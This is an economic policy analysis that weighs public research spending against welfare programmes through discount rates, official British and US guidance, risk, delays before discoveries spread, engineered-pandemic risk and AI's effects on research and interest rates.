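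On balance, the case against pure time preference is stronger, apart from a small allowance for extinction. But pure time preference matters less for most research than for climate change. Over 30 years, a pure time preference of 1 percent reduces the value of a benefit by about a quarter, while a growth term of 1.5 percent reduces it by more than a third. Someone who thinks future people count equally can therefore still prefer to help poor people now. Raising *e* strengthens that preference because it increases both the weight on today's poor and the discount on a richer future.

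### Rates taken from markets

Nordhaus chose values that made the Ramsey rule match actual returns on investment. He reasoned that if ordinary investments earn 5.5 percent a year, a government that puts money into a project earning 2 percent leaves future people poorer than they could have been. Cowen and Parfit reply to this kind of argument that somebody has to make the better investment and pass on the proceeds. If a government cuts research to pay for food aid, for example, it sets none of that money aside for people in 2056.

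Market rates also mostly reflect how living people trade money between different parts of their own lives, and people who haven't been born yet can't bid for government bonds.

The White House's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), has nonetheless relied on bond yields. OMB (2023) averaged the yields on 10-year Treasury bonds from 1993 to 2022, using inflation-protected bonds once they were available. The average after inflation was 1.7 percent, and OMB added 0.3 points to match a different measure of inflation, which gave a rate of 2 percent. The same basic method had given 3 percent twenty years earlier. The rate fell because investors had become willing to lend to the government at lower interest rates, not because future people had become more important.

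The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* accepted the calculation's method as defensible but doubted that such a low rate matched the conditions businesses faced after two years of high inflation. *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, called the discount rate "an ethical choice, not an objective one" and said that drawing a number out of a hat would be equally defensible. That goes too far, because bond yields contain information about expected growth, which belongs in the Ramsey rule whatever one's ethics.

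Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, advise the British Treasury to discount risk-free benefits at 2 percent. They start from the Ramsey rule because it reflects what a government is trying to achieve, then check the result against markets, foreign practice and a survey. Most respondents favoured this kind of welfare-based rate, as did the London research centre CETEx in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. Freeman and Groom think welfare-based and market-based rates differ less than people often claim. Their version of the rule gave 1.875 percent, and British inflation-linked government bonds yielded between 1.7 and 2.2 percent in June 2026.

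Those yields had been much lower in earlier years, partly because the Bank of England was buying bonds. If a government had matched its discount rate to them then, the rate could have been negative, and a pound in 30 years would have counted for more than a pound today. Freeman and Groom would treat a long period of negative yields as a reason to review the official rate, but not to replace it with the market rate.

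Business investment earns a much higher market rate, about 7 percent before tax in the figure American officials use. The argument for using this rate is that taxes and borrowing displace private investment, so a public project should earn at least as much as the investment it displaces. But public spending usually displaces private consumption too. *Circular A-4 (2025)*, an overview of American discounting guidance, describes an alternative, the shadow price of capital, which adds the value of lost investment to a project's cost and then discounts everything at the lower rate for consumption.

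Suppose each dollar of public spending displaces 20 cents of investment that would have earned 7 percent a year forever. At a 2 percent discount rate, each dollar of lost investment is worth $3.50 to society, so each dollar spent on a project costs society $1.50. To break even, that dollar must return $2.72 after 30 years. If the project were instead discounted at 7 percent, it would have to return $7.61.

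The argument for a 7 percent discount rate is even weaker when research money comes out of welfare. Taxes and borrowing stay the same, and poor families spend nearly all of what they receive, so the shift reduces spending on food and rent rather than private investment. A rate based on how much people value consumption now and later fits that choice better. Campbell and colleagues' $3.82 figure uses the 7 percent rate, so it probably makes research look worse than it should in a direct comparison with food aid.

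### What economists and philosophers recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. They asked each to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that would affect later generations. The economists recommended a discount rate and gave the range they could accept. They gave figures for growth, pure time preference, the return on safe investments, and *e*, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. They also said how much weight governments should give to ethics and how much to markets.

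The median recommended rate was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters of the economists found that rate acceptable. They agreed much less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5 percent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the average to 1.1 percent. Most did not simply apply the Ramsey rule. Putting their average answers into it gives about 3.4 percent, compared with their average recommendation of 2.3 percent. On average, they gave ethics somewhat more weight than markets.

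Nesje and the same colleagues later put similar questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons* (2023). The philosophers' median rate was also 2 percent. The team ran both groups' answers through a climate model and got similar emissions paths.

People can agree on the discount rate while disagreeing about the ethics. With growth of 1.5 percent, someone who rejects pure time preference and sets *e* at 1.33 gets a 2 percent rate, and so does someone who sets *δ* at 0.5 percent and *e* at 1. But they would value food aid differently. For a person on a fifth of average income, the first would multiply each dollar by 8.5 and the second by 5.

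The surveys are good evidence of what discount rates specialists would accept for safe, long-lived projects, but weaker evidence for research, whose returns are risky. Expertise in discounting also doesn't give anyone special authority on whether future people should count equally. The 2 percent rate in the British review doesn't independently confirm the surveys, because Freeman and Groom worked on both surveys and the review.

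### Official rates in Britain

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which the Treasury has updated many times, sets out how British officials should judge spending proposals. According to the Treasury, the discount rate was based on private-sector returns until 2003. The Treasury then switched to the Ramsey rule, with a pure time preference of 0.5 percent, an elasticity of marginal utility (*e*) of 1, growth of 2 percent and another 1 percent for catastrophic risk, which gave a rate of 3.5 percent. The rate fell to 3 percent for benefits after 30 years and 2.5 percent for those after 75 years.

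By 2026 some of those numbers were hard to defend. The growth figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, and Freeman and Groom recommended 1.5 percent instead. The 1 percent for catastrophe combined the risks of extinction, individual death and obsolescence without stating how much each contributed. If it were all extinction risk, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. Freeman and Groom kept the 1 percent but used it to account for a different risk, that most public projects bring the greatest benefits when the economy is already doing well.

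The Treasury changed its guidance on October 28, 2026, cutting the main rate to 3 percent. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The cut raises the value of a benefit 30 years away by about 16 percent. That helps research whose gains come late, but also railways, flood defences and any social programme whose benefits come when today's children are adults.

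### Official rates in the United States

OMB sets discount rates for regulation in Circular A-4 and for public spending in Circular A-94. The 2003 version of A-4 tells agencies to test regulations at both 3 and 7 percent. The 1992 version of A-94 sets a main rate of 7 percent for public investment.

In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced Circulars A-4 and A-94. The new Circular A-4 dropped the 7 percent discount rate and set a single default rate of 2 percent, to be updated every three years, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The rate fell gradually to 1.1 percent for very distant effects. The new Circular A-94 set a main rate of 3.1 percent for public investment, including an allowance for risk.

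Neither lasted long. President Trump ordered OMB to restore the 2003 rules on regulation in an executive order quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB withdrew the new Circular A-4 in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, OMB restored the 1992 rules on spending in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

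| Official rate, after inflation | Before the latest changes | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British public spending | 3.5% | 3% |
| American regulation | 2% | 3% and 7% |
| American public investment | 3.1% | 7% |

OMB (2026) lists much lower US discount rates, between 1.1 and 2 percent, based on forecasts of Treasury yields. These rates apply to decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and the memo specifically excludes regulation and public investment. An agency may therefore discount at 2 percent when deciding whether to lease or buy an office and at 7 percent when judging a laboratory's benefits to the public. Congress doesn't have to follow either circular when it votes on research or welfare.

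### How much the rate matters for research

How much the discount rate affects the value of research depends heavily on when the gains arrive. The table applies four rates to Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate that $1 of civil research adds $1.71 to output in its first year, with the gain shrinking by 16 percent each year after that. The lower row delays all the gains by 20 years, which Clancy considers a reasonable lag for basic science.

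| Value today of $1 of civil research | 1.4% (Stern) | 3% (Britain) | 5.5% (Nordhaus) | 7% (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains start at once | $9.83 | $9.00 | $7.95 | $7.43 |
| Gains start after 20 years | $7.44 | $4.98 | $2.73 | $1.92 |

Stern and Nordhaus would value research similarly if it pays off quickly, but if it takes 20 years, Stern's discount rate makes it worth nearly three times as much as Nordhaus's does. So the ethical dispute matters much more for particle physics than for a nearly finished vaccine.

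A low discount rate favours investment over immediate relief, but it doesn't necessarily favour research over social spending, since children's Medicaid also produces benefits decades later. The discount rate doesn't affect the value of cash given to an adult who spends it this month.

Anyone applying equity weights also has to avoid counting growth twice. The 7 percent rate used to calculate the $3.82 already discounts future gains by more than either Stern's or Nordhaus's growth term would. Also reducing the equity weights because people will be richer in 2050 would discount the same dollars again for the same reason.

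### When research makes the future richer

Research complicates the Ramsey rule because the growth it produces makes each later dollar less valuable. This hardly matters for an ordinary budget increase. The extra $30 billion a year that Campbell and colleagues consider raises productivity by at most 0.4 percent, which is too little to change how much anyone values a dollar.

It matters more for Cowen's argument, which depends on raising growth permanently. Suppose research permanently lifts growth from 2 to 2.5 percent. After 70 years, an income of 100 would grow to 563 instead of 400. A discount rate based on the old growth path values all 163 extra units as if they went to someone with 400, though the last unit goes to someone who already has 562. This overstates the gain in wellbeing by about 19 percent when *e* is 1 and about 41 percent when *e* is 2. For projects large enough to change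 growth, Freeman and Groom recommend that governments estimate the effects on wellbeing directly instead of using a standard rate.

Growth also increases the size of the payoff, however. A discovery that makes everyone 1 percent more productive is worth $1 to an economy of $100 and $2 to one that has grown to $200. When *e* is 1, the second economy's extra dollars each count for half as much, so the two effects cancel exactly. In general, a benefit that grows with the economy faces an effective discount rate of

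*δ + (e − 1) × g*

That is 0.1 percent with Stern's values and 3.5 percent with Nordhaus's. Future people being richer is therefore a weak objection to research that raises all incomes by the same percentage, unless *e* is well above 1. It is a stronger objection to research that brings a fixed dollar gain, or whose gains fade as newer ideas replace it.

### Lives saved and people who stay poor

British guidance long used a lower rate of 1.5 percent for health, leaving out the 2 percent for growth because that term makes less sense for health than for money. *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, which covers flood defences, applied the lower rate to risks to life, mental health and some other human costs. A benefit of £1 a year for a century was worth about £54 at the health rate and £30 at the standard one.

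The same difference affects a choice between medical research and medical care. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, research would have to save 156 lives 30 years from now to match 100 lives that treatment could save today. At the old British standard rate of 3.5 percent, it would have to save 281, and at 7 percent, 761.

Freeman and Groom would end the separate discount rate for health but keep most of its effect. They recommend that officials put a money value on health gains, let that value rise as people get richer, and then discount at the standard rate. If the value rises by 1.5 percent a year, health gains are in effect discounted at about 1.5 percent under the new 3 percent standard. This method seems better because officials have to show how fast they think the value of health is rising.

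Health economists disagree about whether people prefer to have good health sooner. In York Health Economics Consortium's discussion *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Matthew Taylor justifies discounting partly by the general wish to have good things early. Hayden Holmes replies that people can't bank health as they bank money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health in old age. If Holmes is right, even a 1.5 percent discount rate may undervalue research on diseases of old age.

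Benefits from research that protects people in a disaster should also be discounted much less. A pandemic vaccine is most valuable when incomes are falling and people are dying, whereas the growth term in the discount rate assumes that people will be richer. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5 percent for pandemic preparedness and similar protection, half the standard rate.

Average growth also doesn't make everyone richer. Suppose the same money could either develop a crop variety that will earn an extra dollar in 2056 for a farmer who will then live on $2,000 a year, or give a dollar today to an American who lives on $20,000. At the standard American discount rate of 7 percent, the farmer's dollar is worth 13 cents today, so the American should get the money. If officials instead compare the two people's actual incomes, with an *e* of 1 and a pure time preference of 1 percent, the farmer's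 dollar counts more than seven times as much as the American's.

This example is not far-fetched, since De Souza and colleagues found that American research brought large productivity gains to poor and middle-income countries.

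## How to count returns that are uncertain and far off

Nobody knows how fast economies will grow over the next century or what investments will earn, so the right discount rate for a benefit that arrives in 2126 is uncertain. The payoff from research is also uncertain, because most projects fail, the successes can take decades to spread, and some discoveries may do great harm.

### When the discount rate is uncertain

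Officials who are unsure of the right discount rate will undervalue distant benefits if they average the possible rates, as Weitzman (1998) showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. At 1 percent, $1 in 100 years is worth 37 cents today, and at 7 percent it is worth about a tenth of a cent. The average of those two values is 18.5 cents, the same as at a constant rate of 1.7 percent. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent gives only 2 cents.

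The chance of a 7 percent discount rate adds almost nothing to the 18.5 cents. The further away a benefit is, the more its present value depends on the lowest possible rate.

| Years until $1 arrives | Value at 4% | Average of the values at 1% and 7% | Constant rate giving that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 cents | 71 cents | 3.5% |
| 30 | 31 cents | 44 cents | 2.8% |
| 100 | 2 cents | 18.5 cents | 1.7% |
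| 200 | 0.04 cents | 7 cents | 1.4% |

The equivalent constant rate falls as the wait grows only if the uncertainty lasts. If the rate jumped at random between 1 and 7 percent every year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the equivalent constant rate would stay at about 3.9 percent however long the wait.

The French economist Christian Gollier reached the opposite conclusion from the same assumptions. He asked how much a dollar invested today would grow to. After 100 years it becomes $2.70 at 1 percent and $868 at 7 percent, or $435 on average. A project that competes with this investment would have to pay $435 for each dollar spent, which implies a discount rate of 6.3 percent. By Weitzman's method it would have to pay only $5.39.

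Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). Both methods had treated a dollar as equally valuable in every possible future. But if investments earn 7 percent for a century, people will be far richer than if they earn 1 percent, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. When *e* is 1, people consume about 321 times as much in the high-return future as in the low-return one, and the $868 does no more good than the $2.70. With that correction, Gollier's method also gives $5.39. Other values of *e* change the figure, but the discount rate still falls towards its lowest possible value.

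Britain has used declining discount rates since 2003, and since 2018 HM Treasury has limited its calculations to 125 years. Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting* (2019) recommends the method for studies that cover a century or more. Few studies of research cover that long a period.

How much declining discount rates strengthen the case for research depends mostly on how long knowledge stays useful. On Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate, in which knowledge loses 16 percent of its value each year, a dollar of civil research is worth $8.55 at a 4 percent rate and $8.75 if the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. In Clancy's calculation, in which the gains never fade, the same change raises the return from about $6.90 to $15.80.

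### A few projects earn most of the value

In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff examined eight sets of data on inventions by firms and universities. The most valuable 10 percent of inventions in each set accounted for 48 to 93 percent of the set's total value.

Reviewers can pick out the best projects only roughly. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the review scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants with their results, and found that grants scored one standard deviation worse led to about 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to score 25 NIH applications, and found that two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different ones. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the test shows only that reviewers struggle to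 rank good proposals, and they may be much better at spotting bad ones.

If an agency makes grants of $1 million, each with a 2 percent chance of producing $250 million and otherwise worth nothing, each dollar returns $5 on average. An auditor who examined 50 of these grants would still find no successes 36 percent of the time and might reasonably conclude that the programme was a waste of money. But if the agency makes 1,000 such grants and their results are independent, its chance of losing money overall is less than one in 100,000.

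Congress should therefore judge an agency by its whole portfolio over many years. Mohsin warns against borrowing too directly from finance, because the risk of a research project is hard to measure in advance and market returns leave out social goals. Funding more projects also doesn't remove uncertainty about the average return on research. If the lower of the Congressional Budget Office's two estimates is right, research adds $2.24 to GDP per dollar spent, however many projects the government funds. Similarly, covering a million children through Medicaid averages out the differences between them, but economists may still have overestimated how much the programme raises earnings.

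Agencies can also reduce the cost of failure by funding research in stages. Suppose a $10 million project has a 10 percent chance of producing $80 million. Its expected benefit is $8 million, so funding it all at once would lose $2 million on average. If a $1 million pilot would reveal whether the project works, the agency would spend the other $9 million only one time in ten. The expected cost would fall to $1.9 million, leaving an average gain of $6.1 million. Economists call the benefit of learning before committing "option value". Even a pilot that was wrong one time in five would leave an expected gain of about $3.1 million.

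The US Department of Energy funds small firms in stages. Sabrina Howell (2017) found that the first-stage grants, of about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, while the second-stage grants, of about $1 million, had much less effect. Private investors may be least willing to fund cheap early tests.

Funding in stages is harder in basic science. According to Mohsin, nobody has found early signs that reliably predict long-run returns for most types of research. A laboratory with no results after three years may be wasting its money or close to a discovery.

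Governments can also test social programmes in stages, as the American cash trials did. But a malnourished baby cannot wait for the results of a pilot, and ending a benefit that families depend on usually does more harm than ending a research grant. Option value is therefore a better argument for trying new research, or new kinds of welfare, than for delaying help that already works.

### Gains that arrive in good times

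In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can usually ignore the riskiness of a public project because it spreads the risk over so many taxpayers. Suppose someone with an income of $100,000 has an even chance of gaining or losing $10,000. When *e* is 1, facing that risk is as bad as losing about $500 for certain. If 1,000 such people share the gamble, each stands to gain or lose $10, and the risk costs them about 50 cents in total.

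The argument holds only if the project's success is unrelated to the state of the economy. If the project pays off mainly when everyone is doing well, the money arrives when people need it least, and spreading the risk does not help.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to end up 20 percent above or 20 percent below its expected size. A research programme pays $200 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, while unemployment insurance does the reverse. Both pay $100 on average. But when *e* is 1, a dollar does 50 percent more good in the bad outcome than in the good one, so the research is worth as much as a guaranteed $80 and the insurance as much as a guaranteed $120.

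The size of this effect is disputed. If the economy varied by only 2 percent either way, the two figures would be $98 and $102. Moore and Vining (2018) recommend adjusting benefits for this kind of risk before discounting them, but conclude that the adjustment is usually too small to matter. Returns in financial markets suggest that it is larger. Over the past century, American shares have earned several percentage points a year more than safe government debt, which is hard to explain unless investors strongly dislike losing money in bad times. Freeman and Groom's allowance of 1 percent a year is moderate and lowers the value of a benefit 30 years away by about a quarter. The fair-value rates in the Medicaid projection include a similar allowance.

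Most research probably yields more in good times. New products sell better when people have money, and productivity gains are worth more in a larger economy. Over several decades, uncertainty about growth can add up to far more than the effect of a typical recession. Some research, such as work on pandemic vaccines or drought-resistant crops, is worth more in bad times.

Several social programmes automatically pay out more in bad times. The number of Americans receiving food stamps rose from about 26 million in 2007 to nearly 48 million in 2013, after the financial crisis. Valuing every dollar of food aid equally, whenever it arrives, therefore understates the programme's value. Giving more weight to dollars that arrive in bad times adds little to the estimated value of pensions, which stay much the same in a recession. Children's Medicaid is a mixed case, because more families qualify in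 a recession but the children's later wages depend on how well the economy is doing.

### How long discoveries take to spread

Clancy's figure of about 20 years from basic science to technology is based on the delay between changes in research funding and changes in productivity in related industries, and on the age of the scientific papers that patents cite. The lag is shorter for applied research and development, which make up most federal R&D.

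New technology takes longer to reach people in the rest of the world. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, adds 54 years before it benefits the average person on Earth. He bases this partly on life expectancy, which reached 72.8 years worldwide in 2019, a level the United States had passed in 1976. The delay looks even longer when measured by income, since average world income, at its recent growth rate, would take 62 years to reach the American level of 2019.

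At a discount rate of 3 percent, $1 of benefit is worth 55 cents today if it arrives after 20 years, but 11 cents if the total lag is 74 years. The extra 54 years is probably too long, because poor countries have lower incomes for many reasons besides the slow spread of technology, including war and bad government. De Souza and colleagues found gains abroad after only about 12 years.

Even when a technology arrives, it is hard to say how much any one grant contributed. Suppose a discovery is worth $1 million a year forever, or about $33 million today at a 3 percent discount rate. If another laboratory would have made it three years later, the grant added only three years of benefits, worth about $2.8 million. A historian of the discovery would probably credit the grant with the whole $33 million.

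Mohsin suggests tracking what rejected applicants accomplish without the grant, but agencies rarely do this. Comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it works well for borderline grants, but it provides little evidence about the strongest ones and misses any benefit that spreads to both groups.

Economists studying children's programmes also have to wait decades, but their task is easier because they know which children were eligible for Medicaid and can find them in tax records 30 years later. There is no similar record of everyone who used a scientific idea. Basic science may therefore have weaker evidence behind it than children's health cover even if its true return is higher, and a government that funds only what it can measure would spend too little on basic science.

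### When discoveries do harm

Research can also make the world more dangerous. Clancy examines the possibility that advances in biology will let small groups design viruses deadlier than any in nature. He calls the period after this becomes possible the "time of perils" and assumes it begins around 2038. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, whereas useful technologies take decades, so the harm may come well before most of the benefits.

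To compare the two, Clancy imagines stopping all science for one year. The time of perils would start a year later, but so would every later gain in income and health. In a simple version, a parent cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of science exposes both to an extra chance *d* of dying in a catastrophe, while only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit. Clancy estimates that the year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through longer life. The harm equals the benefit when

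*2 × d = 0.125% + 0.261%*

so the year of science is worthwhile if *d* is below about 0.19 percent. Clancy's fuller models, which cover the whole world population, put the break-even point at between 0.13 and 0.15 percent. For comparison, Covid-19 killed slightly more than 0.1 percent of the world's population in 2021.

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from a 2022 forecasting tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting events in general. The table shows results from his preferred model, in which a value of 60 means $1 spent on science does as much good as $60 given to people who earn $50,000 a year.

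| Estimate of the danger | Extra yearly risk of death | Value of $1 spent on science |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 |
| Biosecurity specialists | 0.0385% | 48 |
| Break-even point | 0.13% | 0 |

Even on the specialists' forecasts, the benefits are much larger than the harm. The values are high partly because Clancy counts health and income gains worldwide, and because his formula gives a 1 percent rise in income the same value for a poor person as for a rich one. By that formula, $1 for an American living on $20,000 a year is worth 2.5, far below the figures for science, but $1 for someone living on $3 a day is worth about 46, close to the specialists' figure for science. The table shows the average return on science, and the next dollar probably earns less. So Clancy's results favour research strongly over cash for poor Americans, but only slightly,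 if at all, over cash for the world's poorest people.

These figures leave out the possibility of human extinction, which would also destroy everything later generations might have had. The specialists' forecasts imply an extinction risk of about 0.023 percent a year from engineered viruses, more than 100 times the superforecasters' figure. On the specialists' numbers, stopping science for a year would be worthwhile if humanity's long-run future is worth more than 95 to 470 years of the world's present wellbeing, depending on how the model treats health. The future would have to be worth at least 19,000 years of present wellbeing on the superforecasters' numbers.

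Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks. Those most worried about AI also put the chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, killing a tenth of humanity at about 14 times the estimate of those least worried, which looks like general pessimism. If the specialists are right, he thinks there is an even chance that the dangerous discoveries already exist, in which case stopping science would not help. He gives the same odds that faster science would reduce the danger by producing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6 percent chance (25% × 50% × 50%) that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

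He declines to multiply this 6 percent by the value of the whole human future because he distrusts models so far outside experience. That caution is reasonable, but his conclusion depends on it. His own odds imply that a pause would be worthwhile if the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present wellbeing, ignoring the cases in which faster science would make people safer. Many people expect humanity to last longer than that. The forecasts also predate recent advances in AI, and the same people might answer differently now.

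Clancy recommends speeding up science in general while separately paying to reduce its dangers, with special care over work such as experiments that make viruses more infectious. Governments can fund vaccines and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders, even though it is probably impossible to separate useful technology from dangerous technology perfectly. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could "separate the lions from the lambs." Most civil research has little to do with engineered viruses, so the danger they pose is a much better reason to restrict some biology than to move the whole research budget into welfare.

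### Effects that nobody can estimate

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can estimate very distant effects. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit two thousand years ago who spares a pregnant woman's life, not knowing that Hitler will be one of her descendants. Almost everything we do affects which people meet and which children are born, so we cannot foresee most of the consequences of any choice.

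Hilary Greaves answered part of this objection in *Cluelessness* (2016). If we have no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a saint, the two possibilities cancel out and we can ignore them. Greaves thinks cases are harder when we have good reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Research that makes people richer but also more able to destroy one another seems to be such a case.

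This does not automatically favour welfare, because food aid also changes who is born, how long people live and what their children go on to do. Ignoring everything more than 30 years away would exclude the distant effects of both kinds of spending. It would weaken the case for particle physics much more than the case for civil research as a whole, since the gains that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured arrive within 15 years.

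A budget office can discount distant returns because estimates of them are unreliable, without treating future people as less important. Clancy assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends stop being a guide. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this, and extinction and other breaks in economic growth account for the rest. On this assumption, there is a 55 percent chance that past trends will still apply in 30 years and a 22 percent chance that they will in 74 years. The method works only if the research itself doesn't affect whether such a break happens or how well it turns out, and the extinction argument contradicts this condition.

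A fixed cut-off, such as Britain's 125 years, is simpler but arbitrary. Pannell Discussions quotes Weitzman's advice that economists studying possible climate catastrophes should adopt "a more modest tone", and this advice also suits estimates of the returns to research. A budget office could publish the gains over 10, 30 and 100 years rather than a single total, along with the assumptions that would reverse the result. Congress could then see how much of the case for a programme depends on years that nobody can forecast.

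## What changes when AI does research

Nearly all the evidence on returns to research comes from decades when people did the work. AI now does some of it, which could change both the return on the next dollar spent on research and how many people need help. AI may also bring a risk of catastrophe, which the economist Charles Jones has tried to weigh against faster growth.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

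Suppose each discovery needs $1 million of analysis and $1 million of laboratory testing, so a $100 million budget pays for 50 discoveries. If AI cuts the cost of analysis by 99 percent, a discovery costs $1.01 million and the same budget pays for 99. Even free analysis could raise the number only to 100, because each test would still cost $1 million. An agency that kept spending half its budget on analysis would still get only 50 discoveries, because it could pay for only 50 tests and most of its ideas would go untested.

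*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2018) argues that the tasks machines can't do limit the gain from automating the rest. A single doubling of research output would raise productivity by only about 26 percent in the long run, if ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and his colleagues estimated. But if AI takes over more research tasks every year, the effect is like faster growth in the research workforce, and economic growth can speed up.

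Scientists already report bottlenecks of this kind. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. But 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

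Nearly half of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it.

Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey may include too many frequent AI users, because the scientists came from online panels. Google, which sells AI, also employs most of the research team. Both are reasons to doubt the seven hours more than the backlog, which is not good publicity for AI. OpenAI's own data show a similar pattern. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

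This is a good argument for moving some public research money towards laboratories, clinical trials and shared data. AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs have come in fields that already had plenty of data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But money won't remove every delay. Automated laboratories are expensive and mostly do chemistry, and designing a drug faster with AI doesn't shorten a five-year cancer trial. Agencies should also keep paying people to choose unusual questions, since about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

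AI also strengthens the case for a larger research budget, at least in the simple example, where $1.01 million now buys a discovery that used to cost $2 million. Clancy expects AI to reverse the recent decline in the return on research, but doesn't estimate by how much.

### Research that companies now pay for

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that five American technology companies expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. That is more than four times the federal research budget, although most of the companies' investment pays for data centres rather than research. AI companies have solved well-known open problems in mathematics this year, and some academics have accused them of scooping university researchers.

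If a company would solve a problem anyway, a public grant for the same work brings the answer forward by a few months at best. This is a stronger version of Kealey's crowding-out argument than the historical evidence supports, and it may justify spending less public money on some mathematics and computer science.

It applies much less to research whose results a company can't sell. In 2020 the publicly funded RECOVERY trial in Britain found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third. AI could suggest many more uses for old drugs, but no company makes much money by testing a drug that any rival can manufacture.

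Private AI can also make public research more valuable. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that scientists had been building since 1971, largely with public money. Each structure in the archive became more useful once a program could learn from all of them. On balance, private AI seems to be more a reason for governments to change what they fund than to fund less.

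### Fast growth and interest rates

If AI makes people much richer in the future, there is less reason to make sacrifices for them now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates should rise if people expect this. People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save, as do people who expect AI to kill them, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay more interest. With a pure time preference of 1 percent and an *e* of 1, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate after inflation of 2 percent if growth is 1 percent a year, and 31 percent if growth is 30 percent.

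At a discount rate of 2 percent, $100 in ten years is worth $82 today, and at 31 percent it is worth less than $7. A government that expected growth fast enough to justify the higher rate would have little reason to cut food aid for the sake of people in 2036. This argument against funding research is weaker when the research raises everyone's income by the same percentage, because its payoff then grows with the economy.

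In their original 2023 argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. The 30-year Treasury bond yielded 5.3 percent on November 23, 2026, up 0.6 points in a year, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If inflation averages 2 percent, the real rate is a little over 3 percent. Under the same version of the Ramsey rule, that rate is consistent with ordinary growth of about 2 percent. The real yield on ten-year bonds was higher, at 4.41 percent, in January 2000, during the internet boom, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable*.

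AI doesn't seem to explain much of the rise in the long-run real interest rate, which has gone up by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied four estimates of this rate. Adding up the changes in the three days around each major AI release, they found that the estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps in real yields after the American tariff announcement and the start of the war between the United States and Iran.

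Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term yields fell around 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The falls were largest when forecasters took the release as a sign of faster progress. In a standard model, falling yields mean investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance.

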